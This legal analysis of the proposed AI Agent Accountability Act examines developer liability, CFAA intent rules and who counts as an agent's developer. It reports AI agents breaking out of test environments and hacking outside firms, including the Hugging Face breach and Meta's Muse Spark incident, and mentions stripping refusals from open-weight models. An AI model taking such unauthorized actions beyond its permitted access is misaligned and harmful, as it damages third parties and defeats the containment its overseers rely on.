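# Developer liability for missing hacking safeguards under the AI Agent Accountability Act

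## The bill and the gap in hacking law it addresses

The AI Agent Accountability Act is a proposed United States law on computer hacking by AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced it on October 1, 2026. Under the bill, the developer of an agent could face criminal charges and civil suits for leaving out reasonable safeguards against hacking, if the developer knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack. Federal law has no such rule today. Congress wrote the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in the 1980s for people who break into computers on purpose.

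An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits, an agent takes a goal, splits it into steps and works through them. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that this can involve logging into apps, browsing the web, and writing and running code, sometimes for hours without anyone watching. Keith's *Panel* (2026) reports that speakers at a Washington panel in October distinguished the model that makes an agent's decisions from the surrounding software that connects the model to the outside world.

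The developer builds the agent or the model that drives it, and the operator runs the agent on a task. A hospital that rents an agent to handle its billing is an operator, and the firm that trained the model is a developer. Some companies are both. OpenAI had built and was running the agents that broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

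### The developer rule

The sponsors' summary of the bill, as MeriTalk reports it, covers the developer rule in a single sentence. Liability would depend on four things:

1. The defendant is a developer of an AI agent.
2. The agent has hacking capabilities, meaning that it is able to get into computers, or damage them, without permission.
3. The developer knew of those capabilities, or had reason to know of them. People have reason to know something when the facts in front of them would lead a reasonable person to infer it.
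4. The developer failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. A safeguard is any technical or organizational measure that makes hacking by an agent less likely or less harmful, such as a closed test environment or a monitor that can cut the agent off.

The knowledge requirement concerns what the agent can do. The summary mentions no requirement that the developer know its safeguards were too weak or that the agent was about to attack anyone. So a developer who sincerely believed a test environment was sealed could still be liable if a reasonable developer would have done more to seal it. For safeguards, this looks like a negligence standard. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk. It is the usual basis for civil suits over accidents but is much less common in criminal charges.

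A separate rule in the bill would apply CFAA provisions to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA hacking offense.

The AI Agent Accountability Act is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a separate bill that deals with access to online platforms by consumers' AI agents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The names are similar, and Warner introduced his bill on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach.

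### Status in December 2026

The Hawley-Murphy bill has made no visible progress since its announcement, and accounts differ on whether the senators have formally filed it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the two senators as announcing the legislation, while Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they introduced it. Coverage through November gives no bill number, committee or statutory text, so "announced" is the safer description. Only a summary of the rule is public, so any close reading has to rely on the summary's wording.

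The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next one. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to such proposals, predicted at the start of October that none would advance so late in the session. That prediction looks sound, because in mid-November the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) named chip exports as the AI matter on which the outgoing Congress might still act. It listed the AI Agent Accountability Act among proposals for the incoming Congress, along with Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also let people sue over hacking by agents.

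The next Congress will be somewhat more receptive to the idea. Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Murphy will be in the majority, but Hawley will lose the subcommittee chair from which he promoted the bill. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so the sponsors would need several Republicans besides Hawley. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and prefers that companies police themselves (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

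### What the summary leaves open

The largest open question is whether a hack has to occur before a developer is liable. Going by the summary alone, it may not have to. The operator rule mentions damage or loss, but the developer rule mentions only the capability, the knowledge and the missing safeguards. In principle, prosecutors could therefore act against a developer whose agent has never attacked anything, much as a fire inspector can fine a factory with locked exits before there is a fire.

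Other signs suggest that the narrower reading, which requires an actual hack, is more likely. The press release describes a law that would hold companies liable "for hacking incidents", and Hawley said companies would be "on the hook for any damage that is caused". A private civil suit also needs a plaintiff who has lost something. Still, a few words in the statutory text could settle the point either way.

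Several smaller questions also depend on text that the sponsors have not published:

- If a hack has to occur, must the missing safeguard have caused it? A developer who skipped monitoring could argue that the monitor would have missed the attack anyway.
- How much hacking ability is enough? Running a public tool against a known flaw is a hacking capability of a kind, and so is breaking out of a hardened network. The summary sets no threshold.
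- Does the rule cover misuse? An agent may hack because it strays from its task or because a criminal tells it to. The summary does not distinguish these cases, yet they call for different safeguards. Containment helps with an agent that strays. Against a criminal customer, a developer needs the model to refuse.
- What does "recklessly" apply to in the operator rule? Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. In the summary's grammar it is the agent that recklessly causes damage, and courts have so far looked for that state of mind in people and companies. The sponsors presumably mean the operator's recklessness, but then the word "knowingly" in the same sentence needs explaining.
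- Can an attorney general sue to stop a developer who is merely careless? The injunction power, as summarized, applies to those who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA offense. Nobody can attempt or conspire to be careless. The power would reach a careless developer only if the failure to install safeguards itself became a CFAA offense.
- Would the bill amend the CFAA or stand beside it? According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would amend the CFAA. MeriTalk's account has the bill applying CFAA provisions to operators and is silent on where the developer rule would go. Placement matters, because the CFAA forbids one kind of civil suit over software.

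### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers

The CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) defines several offenses. Above the Law reduces the typical one to four elements: a person accesses a protected computer, lacks authorization or exceeds it, acts knowingly or intentionally, and causes a particular harm such as data theft, damage or fraud. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which in practice covers nearly everything connected to the internet.

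The CFAA does not define "without authorization", but it does define "exceeds authorized access", which the Supreme Court read narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a license plate in exchange for money. The Court held that this did not violate the CFAA because the officer was entitled to access that part of the database, whatever his reason. After *Van Buren*, liability depends mainly on whether the person was entitled to access the part of the system they reached.

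That question is usually easy to answer when an agent exploits a flaw or uses someone else's password, because the system was closed to it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers it certain that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown vulnerability to get into another organization's systems would be committing a crime.

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, a 2026 case, concerned the same element but a very different kind of agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser agent that shops for its users. In March, a federal district court barred the company from using it to help Amazon's customers with shopping requests, according to a commentary by Wu. An appeals court ruled in August. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) think the decision shows that CFAA exposure may depend on system architecture, specifically whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's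 servers. They add that, on this interpretation, the CFAA gives businesses limited protection against unwanted agents and leaves them to rely mainly on contract terms and technical barriers.

This does not settle whether a developer is liable when an agent hacks unprompted. Perplexity built its agent to shop on sites such as Amazon, and its users wanted it to go there, so the dispute was about whether it had permission. In the Hugging Face breach, there is little doubt that the agents lacked permission, since nobody at Hugging Face let them in. It is harder to identify a person who intended them to enter. If courts extended the architecture test to such a case, it would probably count against the developer, because no customer's device stood between the agents and their target. But the test would only establish whose access it was, not that anyone intended it.

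Intent matters most in the three damage offenses of section 1030(a)(5), which most closely fit an agent that damages a system. The statute defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. It defines "loss" as the victim's reasonable costs, including the cost of responding to the intrusion and restoring what it affected.

| Offense | Act | Mental state for the act | Mental state for the damage |
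|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Knowing | Intentional |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intentional | Reckless |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intentional | None stated, but the access must cause both damage and loss |

Congress required a less culpable mental state for the damage in each successive offense, and none in subparagraph (C). Both access offenses still require that a person intentionally access a computer without authorization. The transmission offense requires no break-in, but it does require intent to cause the damage.

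Suppose a developer releases an agent while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will break into hospitals, and it breaks into one. The developer has been reckless about the access, but none of the three offenses covers that. Section 1030(a)(2), which punishes obtaining information from a computer, does not cover it either, because it also requires intentional access. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in that section in 1986 to keep people who stumbled into a system out of prison.

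### Hacks that nobody intended

In July 2026, OpenAI made a disclosure about Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon made a similar one about three other organizations. The disclosures prompted law firms to re-examine the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when the bad actor is an autonomous agent.

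A company cannot escape responsibility for an AI agent's act simply by blaming the software. Dickinson Wright points to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on acting through others, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The agent's act is therefore the company's act. But attributing the act to the company does not show that the company intended it. If a robot lawnmower rolls into a neighbor's garden and destroys the flowers, its owner is very likely liable for the damage, although the accident does not show that the owner meant to trespass.

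Criminal law generally requires proof of a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea* or scienter. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* warned in 2025 that prosecutors would struggle to prove this about the person behind a misbehaving agent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that under the Justice Department's charging policy for the CFAA, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. A developer whose staff learn of a break-in days later did not have that knowledge at the time, though one whose staff saw the intrusion under way and let it continue might have.

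Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Bailey has worked on this question from the government's side, where he helped write the policies that steered prosecutors away from good-faith security researchers.

Bailey also doubted that a new law would help, since statutes like the CFAA are supposed to be technology neutral. That objection applies to the Hawley-Murphy bill, which singles out AI agents. It seems the weaker of his two points, because neutrality is a principle of good drafting that Congress is free to depart from. The main risk is that a definition of "AI agent" written in 2026 will fit badly a few years later.

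Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for accountability before Hawley's subcommittee on September 30. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incidents, it would read like a criminal indictment with the defendant's confession included.

Ohm's comparison of the agent to an employee shows a gap in the law. Federal courts hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, by attributing the employee's guilty mind to the company. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have had a guilty mind, but when an agent does the same thing, prosecutors have no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

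Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told senators that a requirement to prove intent, written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws. He pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices as existing routes to accountability. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them responsible for harm without proof of fault. The bill as summarized would not impose strict liability, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable.

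Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, does not think the intent problem is insurmountable. Kajunju argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance. After the second, third or fourth, everyone in the industry would know what agents can do, so a further hack would be at least a knowing one.

This argument has some merit, because criminal law often treats practical certainty as knowledge, and a company running many thousands of agents might be nearly certain that one of them will break into a system. But the access offenses require intention, which is more than knowledge of a risk. The Justice Department's policy also concerns the facts of the particular access, and a company can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that a particular agent is doing so.

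Kajunju's argument would be much stronger under the developer rule, which requires only that the developer knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's capabilities. That standard is lower than recklessness, but Congress has the power to set it. Speakers at the October panel that Keith covered warned against assuming criminal intent merely because an agent broke the law, but also noted that some statutes allow criminal liability for recklessness or on other standards.

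### The civil claim and its bar on design suits

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss through a CFAA violation sue the violator for compensation and an injunction, without waiting for a prosecutor. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The case must involve one of five factors, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to a government computer used for justice, defense or national security.

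None of this solves the problem of intent. The victim has to prove a violation, and every violation requires a particular mental state, so a company that didn't know its agent was breaking in has the same defense in civil court as in criminal court.

The last sentence of Section 1030(g) also bars any action under the subsection for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added it in 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. It excludes claims like those of the laptop buyers who sued Toshiba, partly under the CFAA, over faulty floppy-disk controllers that could corrupt data. Toshiba agreed in 1999 to a settlement with them worth about $2.1 billion.

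An AI agent is software, and a complaint that its developer made it able to hack without adequate restraints is close to a standard claim of negligent design. A victim could try to argue that the bar on such claims does not apply. Leaving a test network connected to the internet, or failing to read the alerts, is a failure of operation and not obviously one of design or manufacture. Recklessness is also worse than negligence, and Hawley wrote of agents designed "in a reckless fashion" in an op-ed on the coming bill, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. These arguments might defeat the bar, but the victim would still have to prove an intentional violation.

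The bar applies only to suits under the CFAA, so victims can still sue under other laws. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a newspaper explainer from August 2026, reported that civil suits against AI companies would most likely rest on negligence, with plaintiffs arguing that the company failed to prevent a foreseeable harm. Dickinson Wright describes two suits that also rely on laws other than the CFAA. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general sued on a consumer-protection theory. State hacking laws help only partly, though, because they too generally require knowing or intentional conduct.

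The last sentence of section 1030(g) bars suits over negligent software design, which creates a drafting problem for the sponsors. A developer who had reason to know that an agent could hack, and who released it without reasonable safeguards, has been negligent in designing software, or very nearly so. If Congress adds the new rule to the CFAA and leaves that sentence unchanged, defendants will argue that it still bars suits under the new rule. A court would probably let the newer and more specific rule prevail, since otherwise private victims could hardly ever use it. An express exception for AI agents would avoid years of litigation over the point.

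## Who counts as the developer of an AI agent

The sponsors have not said publicly who counts as a developer under the developer rule, and MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* does not define the term. The definition matters because several companies often contribute to an agent, and each can install safeguards only in the part it controls.

### The parts of an agent

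An agent consists of a model, the software around it, and settings. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a company produces by training. It writes commands but needs the surrounding software to carry them out. That software passes the commands to a browser or another program, feeds back the results, and stores notes so that the agent can keep track of a long job. Whoever runs the agent chooses the settings, such as the task, the passwords and the level of internet access.

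Most companies that sell access to a model also run it on their own servers, where they can add separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse.

| Part | Who usually controls it | Safeguards that party can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trained it | Training it to refuse attacks, testing how well it can hack, deciding whether to release it |
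| Hosting service | Whoever runs the model on its servers, often the same company | Classifiers, monitoring, closing suspicious accounts |
| Surrounding software | The company that builds the agent | Limiting the agent's tools, sandboxing it, requiring human approval for risky steps |
| Settings | The operator | Withholding passwords and internet access, setting clear limits on the task, supervising the work |

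A company can switch off one kind of safeguard and leave another in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models involved had their usual safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic believes those classifiers and monitoring would have blocked the attacks.

Builders can also swap one model for another. Clubic's *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?*, a French news report, describes how Meta developed Muse, its consumer agent. In April 2026 Meta released its own model, Muse Spark, to replace Anthropic's models in the agent. Less than two weeks before the September launch, engineers were still fixing flaws in the software that isolated the agent. One flaw, which more training of the model could not have fixed, would have let an ordinary user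 search Meta's internal databases.

### Two possible definitions

Congress could define the developer as the company that trained the model, which would limit defendants to a small number of mostly rich companies. It could instead define the developer as anyone who builds a working agent by combining a model with other software. This second definition is closer to the phrase "AI agent developers" in the summary, but it would exclude a company that only sells access to a model.

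The sponsors clearly have the big model companies in mind. Murphy spoke of forcing "the heads of big AI companies" to develop responsibly, and Hawley told the September hearing that the people who made a destructive agent should answer for it. According to MeriTalk, Hawley also referred to companies "developing and training these agents", which suggests that he doesn't distinguish sharply between an agent and its model. The final text is unlikely to exempt the model companies.

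The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, is better evidence. It would create a federal product-liability law for AI. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, for their own use or for other people's. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, and a developer can also be a deployer.

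The bill defines an AI system broadly enough to include both a bare model and a finished agent, and it allows for one system working inside another. So the company that trained the model and the company that built the agent would both be developers. A system's design would also include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a company would find it hard to argue that it never designed its agent to hack.

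If Hawley used the same approach again, the new bill would combine the trainer and builder definitions. He might not, since Murphy did not introduce the earlier bill and that bill covers only civil suits. A definition that includes everyone who "owns" an AI system is tolerable when the penalty is money, but it would be alarming in a criminal statute because a business that bought an agent outright could become its developer without writing any code.

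Other legislators have drawn the line differently. California's AB 316 covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, according to PYMNTS. It can cover so many people because it only removes a defense, the argument that the AI itself caused the harm. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act targets companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. The summary of the Hawley-Murphy bill gives no indication of a similar size threshold.

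The choice of definition determines whom prosecutors and victims can pursue, and the trainer and builder definitions often point to different companies.

### A laboratory that runs its own model

When a laboratory tests its own unreleased model as an agent, the two definitions usually lead to the same defendant, because the laboratory trained the model, built the agent and ran it. OpenAI was in this position in the Hugging Face breach, which it says happened during an internal evaluation.

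The laboratory would also be an operator, so prosecutors could choose between the bill's two rules. They would probably choose the developer rule, because reason to know is easier to prove than knowledge or recklessness.

A drafter would have to make clear that the rule applies before release. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer does this by including people who build a system for their own commercial use. However, some of its tests for a defective product apply at the time of "sale or distribution", and a laboratory may never sell or distribute an internal model. Copying those tests into the new bill could exempt the incidents that prompted it.

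The drafter would also have to allow for tests without the usual safeguards. Laboratories deliberately switch off classifiers to find out what a model can do without them. A law that required every safeguard at all times would forbid the tests that reveal hacking capabilities. It would be more sensible to let laboratories use strong containment in place of classifiers during these tests. Anthropic accepts that testing without classifiers is safe only when the test environment is properly contained.

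### A startup that builds on another company's model

Instinct, a startup with 14 employees, offers an assistant that can book restaurants and cancel subscriptions. Suppose a company like this rents its model from a large laboratory, and the company's agent breaks into a restaurant's booking system to get a table.

The trainer definition makes the laboratory the developer and the startup at most an operator, whereas the builder definition makes only the startup the developer. Neither result is satisfactory, because the laboratory may never have seen the tools that the startup gave the agent, and the startup cannot retrain the model. Whichever company the definition excludes also has less reason to install the safeguards that only it can provide.

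The trainer definition can also give arbitrary results, as the history of Muse shows. While Meta ran its agent on Anthropic's models, Anthropic would have been the developer. Meta would have become the developer when it switched to Muse Spark, even if it had left the rest of the agent unchanged.

It would be better to treat both companies as developers and make each responsible for the safeguards it controls. The drafter would then have to decide how much each may rely on the other. A startup could reasonably expect a reputable laboratory to have trained its model to refuse obvious attacks, but it could not reasonably rely on that training alone while giving the agent an administrator's password and keeping no logs.

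Contracts will complicate this. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term might decide which company pays a civil judgment, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from charging the provider. PYMNTS quotes another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, warning that courts may scrutinize these disclaimers when the party relying on them designed or controlled the agent in practice. The AI LEAD Act would forbid developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers.

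The definition of a builder also needs a lower limit. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, and its users connect it to a model of their choice. Steinberger wrote most of what makes it an agent, but it does nothing until a user supplies the model, so either he or the user could be the builder. Dickinson Wright points out that employees sometimes deploy agents without the knowledge of their IT or legal departments. Under a loosely worded definition, an employee who connected OpenClaw to the office email would be a developer facing criminal charges. A drafter could avoid this by excluding people who only install or configure an agent. The operator rule would still apply to them.

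### An open-weight model that someone else modifies

An open-weight model is a model whose maker publishes its parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. As 葉 explains, these models are harder to oversee because people run them on their own hardware and can remove the safety limits. One method is to edit the parameters until the model stops refusing requests.

Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to hack. A stranger removes the refusals and posts the altered copy online. A criminal then connects that copy to agent software and uses it to attack a hospital.

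Under the trainer definition, the publisher is the developer. The stranger may be one too, depending on how they removed the model's refusals. Further training arguably makes them a trainer, while editing the parameters directly arguably does not, even though the result is much the same. Under the builder definition, only the criminal is a developer. That adds almost nothing to existing law, since the CFAA already covers people who break into hospitals on purpose, and it leaves out the stranger who made the attack easier. Speakers at the October panel that Keith covered expected liability to be harder to establish when several people have modified an open-source model.

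Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer who makes a "substantial modification" to a product becomes liable as a developer, and the original developer is not strictly liable for harm that the change alone caused. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function, design or intended use, and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. Changes that only reduce risk do not count.

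This rule works well for ordinary products but badly for open-weight models, because publishers anticipate that people will remove the safeguards. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how capable a malicious user could make it in areas such as hacking. This was a sensible precaution, but it is also good evidence that OpenAI foresaw such changes. Read literally, the AI LEAD Act would not treat a foreseen removal of safeguards as a substantial modification, so the publisher would lose the protection. The Act has another gap because only a deployer can make a substantial modification. A third party who alters a model and posts it without running it might not be a deployer, though a court could still decide that they had "produced" a new system.

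A drafter would have to say when to judge the publisher's safeguards. The day of release seems the only workable choice, because the publisher cannot monitor or recall copies on other people's computers. Whether a safeguard counts if anyone can remove it is a harder question. If it does not, the only reasonable safeguard for a model that is good at hacking might be to keep it private, and the rule would amount to a ban on publishing such models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defense and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. If Congress wants to settle that dispute, it should do so explicitly rather than through the meaning of "reasonable".

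Publishers will not be able to cite federal test results either. The Trump administration has told developers that its planned voluntary testing program will not cover open-weight models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026).

Some publishers are also hard for US courts to reach. The British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information, including about cyberattacks. When a developer can't be reached, the AI LEAD Act would let victims sue the deployer instead. That may be a fair way to compensate victims, but Congress could not reasonably imprison a deployer for safeguards the developer left out.

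### An outside evaluator that misconfigures a test

On August 5, 2026, Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", a Tel Aviv company that tests how well AI models can hack. According to Meta, the error gave the model internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw in an outside service. Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular.

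Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. OpenAI reported a similar misconfiguration in one of its own tests with Irregular. Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

Anthropic divided the blame more evenly than Meta did. It described a misunderstanding between the two companies, and its own prompt had wrongly told the model that there was no internet access. It listed precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the test and watching the logs during it. It also said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Meta could presumably have made the same checks, though Anthropic's account doesn't prove that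 Meta was careless.

Under the trainer definition, Meta is the developer and Irregular is not, even if the mistake was entirely Irregular's. The operator rule might not cover Irregular either. Anthropic says that in its own case neither company knew the test machines were online, and an evaluator that doesn't know this is careless but probably not reckless. Under the builder definition, the developer is whoever supplied the software that connected the model to its tools, which the public statements leave unclear. If Irregular supplied it, Irregular would be the developer and Meta might escape liability.

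Read literally, the AI LEAD Act makes a firm that tests a model a developer of that model. The Act counts anyone who designs an AI system as a developer, and its definition of "design" includes testing and auditing. The drafters were probably thinking of a company's tests on its own products, but a prosecutor could use the wording against an evaluator.

A new bill should explicitly mention evaluators. The fairest rule would make an evaluator responsible for the test environment it provides and the laboratory responsible for checking that environment before handing over a dangerous model. Similarly, under existing tort law, a company that hires a contractor for unusually dangerous work often remains liable for the contractor's carelessness.

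But the laboratory's responsibility should have limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. The trainer definition would make Anthropic the only developer, even though a foreign government body chose to connect the model. Anthropic did control whether to supply a model without its cyber safeguards, and on what conditions.

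## When a developer knows, or has reason to know, that an agent can hack

Once it is clear who the developer is, prosecutors and victims have to show that it "knew, or had reason to know", in the summary's words, that its agent could hack. Lawyers know the phrase from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and Congress has already used it or similar wording in a few federal criminal statutes. This requirement will probably be easy to meet against the largest AI companies. It is harder to meet against smaller developers, and the wording may discourage some of them from testing their agents at all.

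### From purpose to negligence

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 sorts the mental states of criminal law into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Willful blindness and "reason to know" fall between these four. The table lists the states from most to least culpable and applies each to the fact that matters under the developer rule, that an agent can hack.

| Mental state | What an accuser would have to show |
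|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer wanted the agent to be able to hack |
| Knowledge | The developer was aware that the agent could hack |
| Willful blindness | The developer thought it highly probable that the agent could hack and deliberately avoided finding out |
| Recklessness | The developer was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the agent could hack, and went ahead |
| Reason to know | The developer had information from which a reasonable person would have inferred that the agent could hack |
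| Negligence ("should have known") | A reasonable developer would have found out, by testing if necessary |

The definition of "reason to know" comes from section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. A person has reason to know a fact if they have information from which someone of reasonable intelligence would infer it or act as if it were true. If the person is more intelligent than that, the standard is what someone of their intelligence would infer or do. A court would therefore judge an AI laboratory by what its own experts could work out.

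The "should have known" test assumes a duty to investigate. CLM's *Unfair Standard?* (2014), an insurance-industry article about defending schools against abuse claims, explains that this test covers whatever further investigation would have revealed. The "reason to know" test depends on facts the person already had. Under it, a school principal is not liable for what she would have found by secretly searching a teacher's desk. CLM recommends the "reason to know" test because it favors defendants, but the distinction between the two tests comes from the Restatement.

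The facts a developer knows must also indicate that its agent can hack. In a 1997 case that CLM describes, a California court cleared a hairstyling school whose teacher had molested a student's child, because the warning signs, such as an unusually long handshake, were too ambiguous. AI companies will make the same argument about odd entries in their logs, since an agent that scans a network may be preparing an attack or looking for a printer.

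Suppose a startup adapts a rented model for customer service and never tests whether the resulting agent can hack. The startup has reason to know that it can if its engineers have read that the underlying model can break into corporate networks. If nobody at the startup has come across such information, it doesn't have reason to know, even if a day of testing would have revealed the ability. Under a "should have known" rule, the startup could be liable in both cases.

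### What changed between the op-ed and the announcement

Hawley outlined his plan in a Washington Post op-ed on September 29, two days before he and Murphy announced the bill. According to MeriTalk's paraphrase of the op-ed, prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Hawley also wrote of agents designed "in a reckless fashion". The announced bill, as MeriTalk describes it, sets a lower standard because it also covers developers that "had reason to know". MeriTalk's report on the bill mentions recklessness only in the rule for operators.

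Some of this difference may come from the paraphrase. But "reckless" is Hawley's own word, and a developer is reckless only if it is aware of the risk. The announced rule would also cover a developer that had all the facts but never concluded that its agent could hack.

To show that a developer knew its agent could hack, prosecutors need evidence of what somebody at the company believed, whereas to show reason to know, they need evidence of what information that person had. An engineer who reads an alarming test result and sincerely dismisses it as a fluke does not know that the agent can hack, but probably has reason to know.

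It also means developers would face a stricter rule than operators. This seems defensible, because a developer can usually find out what an agent can do much more easily than an operator can. But it still goes further than what Hawley described in the op-ed.

### Wiretap sellers and pharmacists

The closest wording in federal criminal law is in 18 U.S.C. § 2512, the statute on bugging equipment. It punishes anyone who intentionally makes, sells, ships or possesses a device "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years.

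The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the phrase "having reason to know" in *United States v. Biro* (1998). Spy Shops International, a chain in South Florida, sold transmitters hidden in pens, calculators and wall plugs. A store manager, John Biro, sold one to an undercover customs agent who had said he wanted to listen in on a competitor. On appeal, the chain's general manager argued that the phrase allowed a jury to convict for simple negligence. The court disagreed, relying on an earlier decision that "reasonably should know" requires bad faith and does not punish innocent or inadvertent conduct.

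*Biro* helps the bill's sponsors less than it first appears to. The judges treated "reason to know" and "reasonably should know" as equivalent, which the Restatement does not. The defendants plainly knew what they were selling. They made customers sign waivers, and Biro handled the merchandise with a piece of paper to avoid leaving fingerprints. The decision therefore gives little guidance about a defendant who had the facts but honestly missed their significance.

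The products also differ. Spy Shops charged $720 for a wall plug that nobody would buy except to eavesdrop. The defendants complained that prosecutors had left Radio Shack alone, although it sold a tiny transmitter for $19.99. The court thought that device might be a "marginal case", since performers and newsreaders also wear small transmitters. A general-purpose AI agent, which mostly writes and fixes software, is more like the Radio Shack transmitter. The developer rule would still cover it because, according to the summary, coverage depends on whether the agent has hacking capabilities, whatever its main purpose.

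Prosecutors have rarely used this kind of charge against software makers. Bryan Fleming, who made an app for secretly monitoring other people's devices, pleaded guilty in January 2026, and a judge sentenced him to supervised release and a $5,000 fine. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* calls the case a rare success and describes a charge based on his actual knowledge.

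A drug law is closer to an AI company's situation because it applies to people who sell ordinary, useful products. 21 U.S.C. § 841(c)(2) makes it a crime to distribute certain chemicals "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that someone will use them to make illegal drugs. The sentence can be up to 20 years. In *United States v. Kim*, the owner of a small pharmacy sold cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. He argued that the law was too vague because anyone could buy these remedies over the counter and nothing clearly separated a legal sale from an illegal one. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction.

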